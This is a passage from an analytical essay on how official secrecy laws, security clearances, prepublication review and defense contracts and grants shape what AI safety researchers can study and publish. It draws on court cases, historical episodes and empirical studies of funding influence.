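Britain relies more on criminal law. Under the Official Secrets Act 1989, current and former members of the intelligence services commit an offense if they disclose anything about that work without authority, even something harmless. For soldiers, civil servants and government contractors, disclosing defense information is a crime only if it causes damage or is likely to. The act applies whether or not people have signed anything, and it has no public interest defense, as the House of Lords confirmed in 2002 in the case of David Shayler, a former intelligence officer. A safety researcher on a Ministry of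 Defence contract would normally come under the rule for contractors. A prosecutor would have to show that her disclosure was damaging or likely to be, but she could go to prison even if it also exposed a serious fault.

### Snepp and the price of not asking

American courts have relied mainly on the Supreme Court's decision in *Snepp v. United States* (1980) to uphold prepublication review. Frank Snepp joined the CIA in 1968 and agreed not to publish anything about it without its approval. After he left, he published *Decent Interval*, a book about the agency's activities in South Vietnam, without showing it to the CIA first. A lower court found that he had misled officials into thinking he would submit it.

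The government conceded, for the purposes of the case, that Snepp's book contained no classified information. The justices still ruled that the government was entitled to all of his profits from the book, for which he had already received about $60,000 in advances. They reasoned that an author who relies on his own judgment may reveal something that looks harmless to him but that the CIA, which knows more about its sources, would recognize as dangerous. The CIA's director, Admiral Stansfield Turner, had testified that several sources had stopped working with the agency, others were nervous, and foreign intelligence services were questioning whether to share information with it.

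Justice John Paul Stevens, joined by two other justices, argued in dissent that Snepp's agreement existed to protect secrets and that the government had conceded he revealed none. Stevens also suggested that foreign services might be worried about leaks of classified information, which Snepp's book did not contain. The majority replied that no intelligence service could feel secure if each former employee decided for himself what to publish. Turner's testimony does not settle this disagreement, because he described the effect of Snepp's book "and others like it" together.

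The majority also thought authors had some protection, since an agency would have to ask a court for an injunction to block a passage against the author's wishes. The Knight Institute says authors rarely take disputes to court, because lawsuits are slow and expensive and judges almost always defer to the agency.

Under *Snepp*, a researcher who fails to submit a paper she has a duty to submit breaks her agreement, even if she is right that it contains nothing secret. Safety papers earn no royalties, so a penalty like Snepp's would cost her little. She would worry more about losing her clearance.

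### Five authors against the review system

In 2019 five former government employees, represented by the Knight Institute and the American Civil Liberties Union, challenged the review rules of all four agencies. Their complaint, which Niemeyer summarizes, describes how the system affected particular writers.

Timothy Edgar, who had worked at the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, submitted a book on surveillance for review in October 2016 and got it back with cuts in January 2017. Some of the cuts concerned events after he had left government, and others concerned facts that were already widely discussed. He accepted them all because he did not want to delay the book and wanted to keep "a good relationship with reviewers". He said the duty to submit had stopped him from writing some pieces and changed how he wrote others.

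Richard Immerman, a historian who had also worked at ODNI, waited about six months for a decision on his history of the CIA. He appealed against the cuts and was eventually able to publish roughly 80 percent of what the agencies had first removed. Melvin Goodman, a former CIA analyst, had submitted nine books. Reviews had typically taken less than two months, but the CIA took eleven months to review *Whistleblower at the CIA*, and he believed that all its changes were meant to spare the agency embarrassment. Mark Fallon, a former Defense Department employee, waited about seven months for a decision on his book *Unjustifiable Means*. He said he had since turned down offers to write opinion pieces because reviewers might delay them or raise unjustified objections. The fifth plaintiff, Anuradha Bhagwati, a former Marine officer, had published a memoir without submitting it and feared that the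 department might punish her.

Immerman's appeal is the strongest evidence here that reviewers cut too much, because the agencies conceded most of it. Edgar's experience suggests that counting appeals would understate the problem, since an author who expects to need the reviewers' approval again has a reason not to complain. A safety researcher who publishes several papers a year would need that approval far more often than a historian who publishes a book every few years.

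The government got the case dismissed before anyone had tested these accounts at trial. The appeals court agreed that the authors had plausibly described self-censorship, and this was enough to give them the right to sue. It then ruled against them in June 2021. Its main reasons were these:

- The authors had signed their agreements voluntarily and had given up the right to object to review as such.
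- Agencies have to see a wide range of writing in order to catch the small amount that is secret. Niemeyer compared the process to a funnel.
- A former official who repeats a secret that is already in the newspapers may confirm that it is true.
- The agencies had target times for review, and a few slow reviews of books did not make the whole system unconstitutional.

The plaintiffs had challenged the rules as a whole instead of one particular decision, which made their case harder to win. The appeals court did not decide whether any individual delay was too long. On May 23, 2022, the Supreme Court declined to hear the case, according to the Knight Institute's *Edgar v. Haines* page. That refusal leaves the appeals court's decision in place but is not a ruling on the merits.

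The court asked whether the rules were a reasonable way to protect secrets, and it concluded that former officials had to accept "some give" in their freedom to speak. It did not conclude that the public loses little as a result, and its reasoning allows for the possibility that the rules cause a good deal of self-censorship. The five accounts do not show how much the public loses either, because they come from people whom two campaigning organizations had chosen to represent. The Knight Institute cites an estimate that the review rules cover more than 1.5 percent of the US population, but it also reports that many agencies seem to lack basic statistics on what they review.

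The institute also points out that someone who intends to leak a secret will not send it to the censor first, so review can only prevent accidental disclosures by people who are trying to obey the rules. Review is still useful for AI researchers who have never worked in intelligence, because they are quite likely to reveal something by accident.

### A general finding from classified work

Suppose a safety researcher at an AI company has a Top Secret clearance with access to Sensitive Compartmented Information. She is testing a system in which several AI agents summarize intelligence reports for one another. She notices that the agents tend to drop words like "possibly" and "unconfirmed", so an informant's guess reaches the commander as a fact. She reports this to the program office, which starts work on a fix. She suspects that similar agents do the same in hospitals and law firms, and she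 wants to warn them.

The researcher needed her clearance to find the fault, because outsiders don't see how a military unit combines the models or which mistakes its officers miss. The commander benefits from her finding whether or not she publishes it.

The intelligence reports are secret. The agents' behavior might not be, since anyone could observe it in a commercial model. But the government may classify vulnerabilities of systems and infrastructure that relate to national security, and she has just found one in a system that the military uses. An enemy that learned the system presents rumors as facts could plant rumors. So she can't decide on her own that the general version is safe to release.

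She then repeats the experiment at home with news articles and a public model, gets the same result, and writes a paper that does not mention the military. She may still have to submit it, because Form 4414 covers writing that she has reason to believe derives from SCI, and she ran the experiment only because she had seen the fault at her job. The Department of Defense's rules may also cover the paper if a reviewer decides that it concerns military matters.

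She submits the paper. A reviewer may clear it within two weeks, since a test on news articles contains no secrets. Or the reviewer may refer it to an intelligence agency whose reports the system handles, as all four agencies' rules allow, and she may wait months. By then the company may have replaced the model she tested. The reviewer could also remove the sentence saying she has seen the problem in real use. The rest of the paper would be accurate, but it would seem to describe a problem found only in the laboratory, and a hospital would have less reason to act on it. The appeals court's argument about confirmation supports this cut, since readers would believe her because she was in a position to know.

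A researcher with a clearance may have to wait for review before publishing a test that a colleague without one could run and publish the same week. She can't just suggest the test to him, because the suggestion might reveal classified information she has seen. After going through this once, she may choose a different subject for her next paper. A count of redactions would miss that choice, because no reviewer would have forbidden anything. Her contract may also restrict publication, separately from her clearance.

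The same researcher might have no trouble on a less secret project with a reviewer who knows AI and answers quickly. The example shows what the rules permit, but it is unknown how often they would produce the worse outcome, because the evidence on delays comes mostly from books by former intelligence and military staff.

### What secret access does to judgment

The review rules affect what a researcher can say publicly. Access to classified information may also change how she weighs what other people tell her, even if she never wants to publish anything.

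In late 1968, Daniel Ellsberg, the analyst who later leaked the Pentagon Papers, warned Henry Kissinger about the effects of having security clearances, according to Ellsberg's memoir *Secrets* (2002). Ellsberg had held more than a dozen special clearances above Top Secret, and Kissinger was about to become President Nixon's national security adviser. Ellsberg told him that he would first feel exhilarated, and then foolish for having written about the same subjects for years without knowing the secrets. Within a few weeks he would forget that he had ever lacked them and would think everyone without them was a fool. Eventually he would discover that secret information is often wrong, but by then he would find it hard to learn from anyone without a clearance. He would spend each conversation wondering what the speaker would say if he knew what Kissinger knew, and would soon stop listening.

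Ellsberg wrote this more than thirty years after the conversation and after breaking with the government over the war, so his account is hardly neutral. He was also describing himself and the officials he had known, with no comparison group. But the mechanism he describes does not require bad faith. A cleared official does know things that an outsider doesn't, and on some questions the outsider's opinion is out of date. The mistake is to assume the same is true of questions where the secrets don't help. A researcher who has read a classified report on an enemy's drones may have learned nothing from it about whether her own side's model follows instructions reliably, and an uncleared academic may know a great deal about that.

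Some experimental evidence suggests that people overrate secret information. *The Secrecy Heuristic* (Travers, Van Boven and Judd, 2014) reports three experiments on judgments about foreign policy. In the first, people gave more weight to secret information than to public information when making recommendations about political candidates in a foreign country. The second used two real government papers, one from the State Department and one from the National Security Council, that disagreed on whether the United States should try to stop a sale of fighter jets between other countries. The experimenters told some participants that the first paper had been secret and the second public, and told the rest the reverse. People tended to think better of whichever paper was labeled secret. Since the experimenters swapped the labels, the quality of the papers can't explain the result.

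In the third experiment, everyone read the same 1978 National Security Council memo about selling fighter jets to Taiwan. Those who believed it had been secret rated it more highly than those who believed it had always been public. They also thought better of the decision officials had based on it.

The experiments show that a secret label can raise people's opinion of a document even when the label is no guide to the document's quality. But the participants were members of the public reading about unfamiliar subjects, and they had little besides the label to judge by. A researcher who can inspect the data behind a secret report is better placed to judge it, and years of reading disappointing intelligence may make people less impressed by secrecy. Outside the experiments, a secret label can also be a reasonable clue to quality, because governments do classify some of their best information.

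The third experiment may matter more for the researcher's audience than for the researcher. If she says she has seen classified evidence that a system is safe, people may trust her conclusion more than they would trust the same evidence in a public paper, even though they are less able to check it. Ellsberg warned of an effect in the other direction, in which the person with access stops taking outsiders seriously. Together, the two effects would leave her with more influence and fewer people able to correct her.

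A researcher with a clearance can guard against overvaluing secret evidence by asking how convincing she would find it if she had read it in a newspaper. She can also ask experts without clearances about the parts of the problem that aren't secret, such as whether a particular kind of test can detect deception at all.

### Losing a clearance

A clearance is valuable partly because the government can take it away. Most revocations have nothing to do with anyone's opinions, and a contractor's employee who faces one over debts or undisclosed contacts with a foreign government can normally see the reasons and contest them at a hearing. But in *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court held that nobody has a right to a clearance, and courts have since been reluctant to second-guess the government's judgment that someone is a risk.

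The most famous withdrawal of a security clearance followed a dispute over weapons policy. J. Robert Oppenheimer had directed the Los Alamos laboratory, which built the first atomic bombs. In 1949 he chaired a committee of scientists that advised against a rush to build the hydrogen bomb. The Atomic Energy Commission suspended his clearance in December 1953, and a board heard the case the following spring. The board found him loyal but voted two to one against restoring his clearance, partly because of his conduct over the hydrogen bomb. On June 29, 1954, the commission voted four to one to withdraw the clearance, one day before it was due to expire.

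The commission said it based its decision on defects in Oppenheimer's character and on his associations, not on his opinions about the bomb. It had some grounds, since Oppenheimer had had many communist friends and admitted lying to security officers in 1943 about an approach made on behalf of the Soviet Union. But officials had known most of this when they cleared him in 1947. Revoking his clearance a day before it expired also did very little to protect secrets, while the public verdict ended his career as a government adviser. In 2022, 55 years after his death, Energy Secretary Jennifer Granholm vacated the decision because the process had been unfair.

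In April 2025 President Trump used the power more openly and extended it to an employer. He had fired Chris Krebs, the head of the government's cybersecurity agency, for publicly rejecting claims that the 2020 election was rigged. Trump now revoked any clearance Krebs still held and ordered an investigation of his time in office. He also suspended, pending a review, the clearances of people at organizations associated with Krebs, including the security company SentinelOne, where Krebs worked. The company said that fewer than ten employees had clearances and that it expected no material effect on its business. Krebs resigned a week later to fight the order.

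Krebs's statements about the election were public and revealed no secrets. For safety researchers, the treatment of SentinelOne may be more worrying. An AI company with a large classified contract has much more to lose than SentinelOne did, so its managers would have reason to discourage a researcher from criticizing the government even if she had no clearance herself. Two cases seventy years apart show that the government can use clearances to punish speech, though not that it often does. Still, a researcher deciding whether to speak may give more weight to one well-known example than to thousands of routine renewals.

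### Cryptography and secrecy outside government

Events in late 2026 suggest that even a researcher who never applies for a clearance may face these restrictions if her work becomes sensitive enough.

Cryptography is the mathematics that keeps messages and payments secure. In a joint statement on December 5, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said that while testing unreleased models, researchers at both companies found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They reported the weaknesses to the government. The companies say these are not an immediate threat to the public and don't affect the newer standards designed to resist quantum computers.

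The NSA, the country's main codebreaking agency and part of the Department of Defense, then reportedly asked for a pause in research as well as a report. Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story, cited two anonymous sources who said that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all paused AI-powered cryptography research at the agency's request. One said that Anthropic's work had been on hold since October, and both said that Google's had nearly stopped in November. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) also reported that the administration had asked for a pause, but said it was unclear whether all the companies had complied. The joint statement does not mention a pause, but it says that the companies consulted the government closely on "what to disclose and when", restricted access to the findings, and are not publishing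 their methods or exactly when they made the discoveries.

The NSA is considering requiring people in the AI industry to hold clearances for sensitive cryptography work and demanding a first look at any significant codebreaking results, according to Geo News. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them. One of its sources said that some foreign cryptographers might be unable to see their own work once the government classified it.

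The legal basis for this is uncertain. The executive order that governs most classification applies to information that the government owns, controls or has had produced for it, and it excludes basic scientific research not clearly related to national security. Research on breaking widely used codes is clearly related to national security, but a company's own mathematics does not obviously belong to the government. Requiring clearances would partly avoid this problem, because each researcher would then sign a secrecy agreement like the ones that caused the plaintiffs in *Edgar* to lose.

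There are good reasons to keep such findings quiet for a time. A published method for breaking a common code would help criminals and hostile states before banks and hospitals had replaced the code. Security researchers routinely give a software company time to fix a fault before they publish it. OpenAI's Sam Altman said that encryption was a special case and that the government was right to decide "who sees what when". Secrecy did not prevent a public warning here. The NSA announced on December 2 that some important cryptography was weaker than people had believed, and according to Geo News this prompted Google and Mozilla to speed up their move to stronger methods. VandeHei reported that the warning came sooner than even the companies had expected.

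The pause is harder to defend than the delay in publishing, because it stops researchers from learning things as well as from sharing them. Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, told Reuters that foreign companies would carry on with the research and that nobody can maintain "a monopoly over math". The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, argued that attempts to break a system make it stronger. Anthropic and OpenAI cited her in their joint statement for the view that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. The citation is odd, because both companies had reportedly slowed their own research, and it suggests that they did not fully agree with the request.

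Cryptographers at AI companies aren't necessarily safety researchers, but these discoveries came from pre-release tests of new models' abilities, which are a central part of safety work. The NSA's involvement in such tests goes beyond codebreaking. VandeHei reports that it examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them. He considers this sensible, and the NSA may well be the only federal agency with enough skilled people to do it. But a company that needs the agency's goodwill for its next model may find it hard to refuse a request to pause some research.

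The government may also withhold safety findings from the people who build AI models. According to a letter from the Office of Senator Budd (2026), an executive order lets the NSA's director decide when it is appropriate to share government assessments of frontier AI models with developers and researchers. Budd's office argues that open findings help later researchers. A safety researcher without a clearance could therefore be working on a model without access to the government's record of its most serious known fault.

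## Contracts, grants and dependence on defense money

A safety researcher who never sees a secret may still depend on a defense institution for her salary, her computers and her students' stipends. Money can affect her independence in four ways:

- The institution chooses whom to fund, so people whose views it dislikes may never establish themselves in the field.
- It chooses which questions to pay for.
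- It may control what she publishes about the work.
- She may drop a question or soften a criticism because she expects it to displease the funder, although nobody has asked her to.

A funder's choice of which people and questions to support mostly affects the agenda of a whole field, while publication terms affect what an individual researcher can say publicly. Fear of displeasing a funder can affect both, and perhaps eventually the researcher's judgment. Every funder has to choose people and questions, including the foundations that support safety research, so choosing doesn't by itself indicate capture. It becomes a problem when most of a field's money comes from funders who want the same thing.

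### What the Pentagon asks universities to study

The Department of Defense influences university research partly through its calls for proposals, which describe the work it hopes to fund. For *Basic Research, Lethal Effects*, Widder, Gururaja and Suchman (2024) collected 46,175 calls from the US government's grants website, of which 9,292 came from the department. Excluding files that were not PDFs left 7,187 documents from 2007 to 2023. They used keyword searches and software that groups similar texts to find calls about AI and programs that recur from year to year, then interpreted a selection rather than reading every document closely.

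Widder and colleagues mainly criticize the idea of "basic research", which the US Department of Defense defines as study that seeks knowledge without specific applications in mind. Some researchers who would refuse to work on weapons accept military money for basic research. Widder and colleagues argue that the label lets these researchers avoid thinking about military uses, even though the department's calls for proposals steer them towards those uses. For example, the 2024 call for the Vannevar Bush Faculty Fellowship invites "blue sky" research but requires it to relate to long-term national security needs, and also aims to train students for the defense workforce. An Army call for research on lidar, which measures distances with lasers, mentions targeting for field artillery. Applicants therefore have a reason to describe their work in military terms, and in time they may choose problems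 that fit those terms.

Several of the calls concern faults that safety researchers also study. In 2017 and 2018, some criticized the "crippling fragility" of deep learning, the technique behind today's leading AI models, and several told applicants not to use it. A few years later, the calls treated military AI as inevitable but still acknowledged many of the same faults. Widder and colleagues call this the "one small problem" pattern, in which a call praises a technology, acknowledges that it fails under realistic conditions, and offers money to fix the failure. A researcher who wins such a grant can do excellent work on making an autonomous system reliable, but the grant does not pay her to ask whether the military should have the system.

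Researchers also influence the department. New techniques appeared in its calls for proposals soon after they became prominent in universities, and one social science program changed the phrase "belief formation" to "belief propagation", the name of an algorithm. Widder and colleagues therefore describe the relationship as "mutual enlistment".

Their study shows what the department asks for, but not which proposals it accepted, what the winners did, or what they would have studied with other money. A call that mentions artillery may end up funding ordinary optics. Sireesh Gururaja, who co-wrote the study, acknowledges that military funding partly supports his other work, yet he still published a sharp criticism of such funding, which is slight evidence against the gloomiest reading of the study.

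### Permission to publish

University researchers have some protection against funders who want to control their papers. The *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985), a directive from President Reagan, defines fundamental research as basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share broadly. This excludes work such as industrial development and production, whose results companies or governments ordinarily restrict. According to a White House statement from the Reagan Library (1985), the results of fundamental research should remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". If the government needs to keep such research secret, the directive requires it to classify the work, a more formal step than asking a professor not to publish.

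Defense contracts often have stricter terms. A standard clause in the department's procurement rules, DFARS's *Disclosure of Information* (2016), forbids a contractor to release any unclassified information about the contract, or about any related program, to anyone outside its own organization. It makes three exceptions:

- the department's contracting officer has approved the release in writing;
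- the information is already public;
- the project involves no sensitive defense information, and the contracting officer has determined in writing that it is fundamental research.

The contractor must ask for approval at least ten business days before the release and state what it wants to release, in what medium and why, according to the clause's text on FindLaw. It must put a similar requirement in its subcontracts, and subcontractors must send their requests through the main contractor. The clause does not list grounds for refusing a request or set a deadline for the contracting officer to answer.

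This clause binds the contractor, whereas prepublication review applies to a person even after they change jobs. A small safety laboratory subcontracted to a drone manufacturer might find that the drone's software loses track of civilians in heavy rain. To publish this, the laboratory would have to send its request through the manufacturer whose product it criticized. Even if the contracting officer approved the paper, the manufacturer would learn of it early and could decide whether to hire the laboratory again.

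Grants do not normally contain the clause, and the department has tried to keep it from applying to university science. It sent its agencies a memo on the subject, *Contracted Fundamental Research* (2008), and later changed the clause to address fundamental research (Department of Defense, 2013). Its guidance generally treats basic research, and applied research on a university campus, as fundamental, except in rare cases where the applied work is likely to reveal how well a military system performs. Safety tests of a real system are more likely than most university research to fall under that exception.

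The exemption also depends on an official's written decision. In its guidance *Objectionable Clauses*, the University of Texas at San Antonio says the clause "continues to be a problem for many universities". A task force whose report appears on the website of COGR, an association of research universities, analyzed 138 cases of awards with restrictions on publication or on foreign staff. In 105 of them the funder had proposed limits on publication, and 47 of those involved this clause. The task force counted only awards with restrictions, so its figures do not show how common such restrictions are, and universities may have negotiated some of them away.

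### Nuclear money and the think tanks

Experts on nuclear weapons policy, like many safety researchers, assess a dangerous technology that some of their funders want to keep. In *No such thing as a free donation?*, Egeland and Pelopidas (2022) studied where these experts' employers get their money. They started with the top 40 foreign policy think tanks and the top 40 defense think tanks in a 2017 ranking, a total of 53 because many appeared in both categories. They excluded seven that disclosed too little and one that works on corruption, leaving 45.

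Egeland and Pelopidas searched the donor lists and annual reports of 45 think tanks for two kinds of funder with an interest in keeping nuclear weapons. Of these think tanks, 58 percent listed companies that make or maintain nuclear weapon systems, 91 percent listed governments that rely on nuclear deterrence, and 56 percent listed both. Egeland and Pelopidas conclude that every think tank in the sample had taken such money. But their percentages imply that only 42 of the 45 listed either kind of funder, so the conclusion must rest partly on something else, perhaps on the nine think tanks formally linked to such governments.

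The definition of an interested government covers 39 countries, including all the members of NATO in 2019, so even a modest grant from Norway counts. The sums varied greatly. The Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington disclosed receiving between about $1.6 million and $3.6 million from 11 nuclear contractors in one year, while some think tanks received only a small part of their income from interested funders. Because many donor lists give no amounts, Egeland and Pelopidas could not calculate how far the field depends on this money. They also could not tell whether it went to the people who write about nuclear weapons.

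To find out how the money affected research, they interviewed nine current or former think tank analysts and four grant managers in 2020 and 2021. Direct censorship was rare, but one analyst resigned after a director canceled a research project and blamed pressure from its main funder. Another described a think tank that closed when a government suddenly withdrew its grant, which the analyst attributed to the think tank's critical work on nuclear deterrence. Self-censorship was much more common, and all but one or two of the nine analysts admitted to it. When asked whether they had ever avoided a topic because donors or managers would dislike it, one analyst answered "all the time".

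Some funders wanted this caution. A former grant manager for a foreign ministry said that the ministry's main deterrent was "the ability to deny opportunities for funding in the future". The manager for a weapons contractor cared little about the research the company paid for, and hoped that recipients would think twice before contradicting the company's interests. These admissions are some evidence of the deliberate pressure that Carpenter and Moss require for a finding of capture, though they come from very few people.

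Egeland and Pelopidas think that the choice of whom and what to fund matters more than censorship or self-censorship. An analyst who defends nuclear deterrence may be sincere, but she might not have had a career in the field if she had disagreed with it. They also cite historical research on NATO administrators who agreed in the 1980s to stall funding for studies of nuclear winter, the severe global cooling that might follow a nuclear war. Scientists had not yet settled whether it would happen, and stalling the funding meant that fewer people would reach a conclusion, without the administrators having to change anyone's mind.

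Egeland and Pelopidas's study cannot show how much the money changed what think tanks wrote, because it had no comparison group of similar think tanks without such funding and did not compare publications from before and after a grant. They found some interviewees through others and did not intend the group to be representative, so people with grievances may be overrepresented. Most experts may also favor deterrence because they find the arguments for it convincing, and funders may then support them for holding that view. Egeland and Pelopidas claim only to have made their hypothesis plausible. In a shorter account, *Nuclear Weapons Stakeholders Threaten Independent Analysis*, they add that experts with such funding do not necessarily do poor or biased work, and that close relations with a government can help with some questions.

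The interviews also suggest that the terms of funding matter. One analyst, whose think tank had close ties to its main funder, felt some security because the funder could not easily withdraw. The analysts disagreed about whether having several donors helps. One thought it gave researchers more freedom, and another said the need to please everyone reduced the work to a banal consensus.

### Experts who know which side hired them

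An experiment can separate the effect of a client from the opinions of the people who choose to work for it, which is hard to do with interviews. In *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues (2013) paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to assess sex offenders' risk of reoffending. They led some to believe that the prosecution had hired them, and others that the defense had.

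The experts received two days of training, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Forensic Experts May Be Biased By the Side That Retains Them*. Weeks later they met a real attorney and all scored the same four files, which they thought came from a large batch of cases. Those who believed they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher risk scores than those who believed they were working for the defense. The largest difference was 0.85 standard deviations. If the scores in each group follow a bell curve, that difference puts the average prosecution expert above about 80 percent of the defense experts.

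The Association for Psychological Science's *Predicting Sexual Crime* reports that the experts' bias was much larger on the more subjective of the two standard scoring tools they used. Not every expert showed this bias. Daniel Murrie said in Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court* that people talk about hired guns but "nobody thinks they're the hired gun".

Both groups received payment, so the experiment measured the effect of having a side more than the effect of money. The job was also short, and a researcher who hopes for years of renewals might favor her client more. However, a researcher whose colleagues can check her work might favor her client less. By analogy, a safety test with fixed scoring rules should leave less room for bias than a general opinion on whether a system is ready for use. The comparison with a trial is imperfect because a prosecutor wants a particular answer, while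 a military testing its own equipment may want an accurate one.

People also choose their clients. Neal (2016), in *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?*, surveyed 206 forensic psychologists in places with the death penalty. About 68 percent would accept death penalty cases from the prosecution, the defense or the court, and 20 percent would accept none. Another 9 percent would refuse only the prosecution, and nobody would refuse only the defense. Those who refused the prosecution, or refused all such cases, tended to oppose the death penalty more strongly than those who would work for anyone. Similarly, if researchers who distrust military AI turn down defense money, those who accept it will already view military AI more favorably on average. A survey that found this difference would not show that the money had changed their minds.

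A more recent experiment found a weaker effect. Otzipka and Volbert (2026), in *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, asked 159 psychologists and psychology students to judge the credibility of a statement in a child abuse case. The side that had supposedly hired them made no significant difference to their ratings, but those working for the defense put more emphasis on evidence against the statement than those working for the prosecution did. A structured method of weighing rival explanations, first developed for intelligence analysts, did not correct this. Similarly, a safety researcher might rate a system accurately but still write a report that gives more space to its strengths than to its faults.

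### Did military money redirect Cold War science?

A funder with enough money might change a whole science, and historians disagree about whether the American military did this after 1945. In the early 1950s, nearly all federal money for university physics came from the Department of Defense and the Atomic Energy Commission, which built nuclear weapons. Paul Forman argued in *Behind Quantum Electronics* (1987) that this money turned American physicists towards techniques and devices the military could use, such as atomic clocks and masers, the forerunners of lasers. He thought the physicists had lost control of their discipline and were deceiving themselves in believing that they were using the military's money for their own ends.

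Daniel Kevles replied in *Cold War and Hot Physics* (1990) that Forman assumed physics had a proper course from which it could be diverted. Kevles held that physics is whatever physicists do, and they had done a great deal with the new money. He agreed that physics had become part of the national security system, but he saw physicists as willing and influential partners. The same agencies also paid for particle accelerators, many of which served research with no obvious military use.

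Neither historian could observe what physicists would have done in the 1950s with civilian money. Kevles's objection is weaker against a similar claim about AI safety, because safety research has a purpose beyond satisfying researchers' curiosity. Critics can name a serious way AI systems might fail, check whether anyone is studying it, and find out who refused to fund the research.

Naomi Oreskes identified omissions of this kind in *Science on a Mission* (2021), her history of American oceanography. The US Navy needed to hide its own submarines and find the enemy's, so it paid generously for research on the sea floor, deep currents and how sound travels through water. Oreskes accepts that this produced excellent science. In 1977, Alvin, a small research submarine funded by the Navy, carried the scientists who first saw the animals living around hot springs on the Pacific floor. But oceanographers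 gave much less attention to marine life than to the physics of the sea, and for years secrecy kept detailed maps of the sea floor from many geologists who could have used them.

Many oceanographers remember the Navy as a generous patron that let them follow their own interests. Without its money, the United States might have had much less oceanography, including marine biology. Oreskes's examples show that a field can produce outstanding work and still neglect questions that its patron does not need answered. An AI safety field that relied on military money might similarly learn a lot about whether AI systems obey commanders, but much less about what they do to civilians.

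### When defense grants leave researchers free

The main reply to these worries is that broad, open defense grants have often left researchers free to choose their problems and publish the results, and the oceanographers' experience supports it. Even some strong critics of military AI accept this. In *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research*, Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024) do not ask universities to give up military money. They describe defense funding as "neither new nor a major threat to academic freedom" when the research has only diffuse military benefits or no connection with combat.

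They are concerned about research that leads directly and quickly to deadlier weapons. They expect that as militaries come to rely on AI weapons, governments will treat AI research as a security matter, censor publications and restrict international collaboration. They therefore want universities to treat military money as cautiously as they treat industry money. Their position paper has no data on how free grant holders have been, but its distinction between weapons research and more basic work roughly matches the publication rules. A professor with a grant for basic research can normally publish, while a contractor improving a weapon needs permission.

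Safety research can fall on either side of that distinction. A grant to study why image recognition fails on unfamiliar scenes has widely spread benefits, whereas a contract to reduce the errors of a particular drone's targeting system directly improves a weapon. A laboratory may start with the grant and accept the contract two years later because its results proved useful. Its staff and subject will hardly have changed, but it may now need approval to publish.

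Some universities try to separate the two kinds of work. Carnegie Mellon University gets 42 percent of its research funding from the department, according to Widder and colleagues. By default, its academic departments accept military money only if they can publish freely, though they can make exceptions. Semi-autonomous units carry out restricted work. Such arrangements do not reassure Widder and colleagues, whose main objection is moral. They hold that researchers on basic grants still contribute to war, which could be true even if they are completely free to publish.

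### Anthropic and the cost of refusing

The dispute between Anthropic and the Department of Defense shows how much a supplier can lose by refusing a powerful customer's terms. Anthropic, which had one of the July 2025 contracts, wanted assurances that the department would not use its Claude models for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. The department wanted access for all lawful purposes. In February 2026 President Trump and Defense Secretary Hegseth accused the company of endangering national security and declared it a "supply chain risk", and in March the department made the designation formal. The label more often goes to companies with suspected ties to hostile governments, according to Croxton (2026) in *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'*.

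The designation threatened Anthropic's own contract. It also restricted defense contractors' use of Claude in their work for the Pentagon, so even contractors with no opinion on autonomous weapons had a reason to find another supplier.

Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had relied on two separate laws (Press Rundown, *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic*, 2026). In August a federal judge in California ruled for the company on one of them. According to Kelley's *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (2026), she found that Anthropic's products were not a meaningful threat to national security and that the designation was "unlawful retaliation" for the company's criticism of the Pentagon's position on the use of AI.

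On September 25 the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it from performing national security tasks (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The ruling lets the department keep removing Claude from its systems and barring it from defense work. Anthropic said it disagreed and was considering further review.

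The two rulings do not directly contradict each other, because they concern different laws and a department can reasonably worry about a supplier while also wanting to punish it. An army that relies on a model in combat needs to know that the maker will not change the model's behavior without warning. But the appeals court's reasoning gives other AI companies a reason to be careful about limits on military use. If a company insists on such limits, the department may treat its ability to build them into the model as a security risk.

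Anthropic could afford to refuse because most of its business came from other customers and it could pay for two lawsuits. The department could do without Anthropic because OpenAI and other companies were willing to supply it. Anthropic and the government still cooperated later on cryptography.

### What a small laboratory could lose

The department could pressure a laboratory with ten employees by letting a contract expire without giving a reason, and it would not need a special designation to do so. In *Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr* (1996), the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment protects government contractors from losing existing work in retaliation for their speech, but it left open whether the amendment also protects people who apply for new contracts. A researcher would also have to show why the department turned her down, and a program office can nearly always point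 to a limited budget or a better proposal.

A laboratory has more to fear from losing defense money if it cannot replace the money quickly. Suppose a laboratory spends $2 million a year, gets $1.2 million of this from a single defense program and has $400,000 in savings. If the program ends, the laboratory loses $100,000 a month and runs out of savings in four months, perhaps before a foundation has decided on a new application. If the program had supplied only $200,000 a year, the savings would cover the loss for two years. The laboratory's director has much more reason in the first case to worry about how a program manager will react to a critical paper.

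The risk can differ just as much within one institution. A university may get less than half of its research money from the military while one of its professors gets all of hers that way. If she has tenure and loses the grant, she will lose students and equipment but usually keep her job. A researcher on a temporary contract in the same group could lose her income and, if she is a foreign citizen, possibly her right to stay in the country.

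Anthropic wanted a say in how the military used its product, which few grant holders ask for. The dispute was not about a test result or a paper, so it does not show that the department punishes researchers for unwelcome safety findings. A laboratory that sells only tests also threatens military operations less than a company that can change the model, so the fear that Judge Katsas accepted as reasonable would seldom apply to such a laboratory.

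## Moving between the Pentagon, its contractors and AI companies

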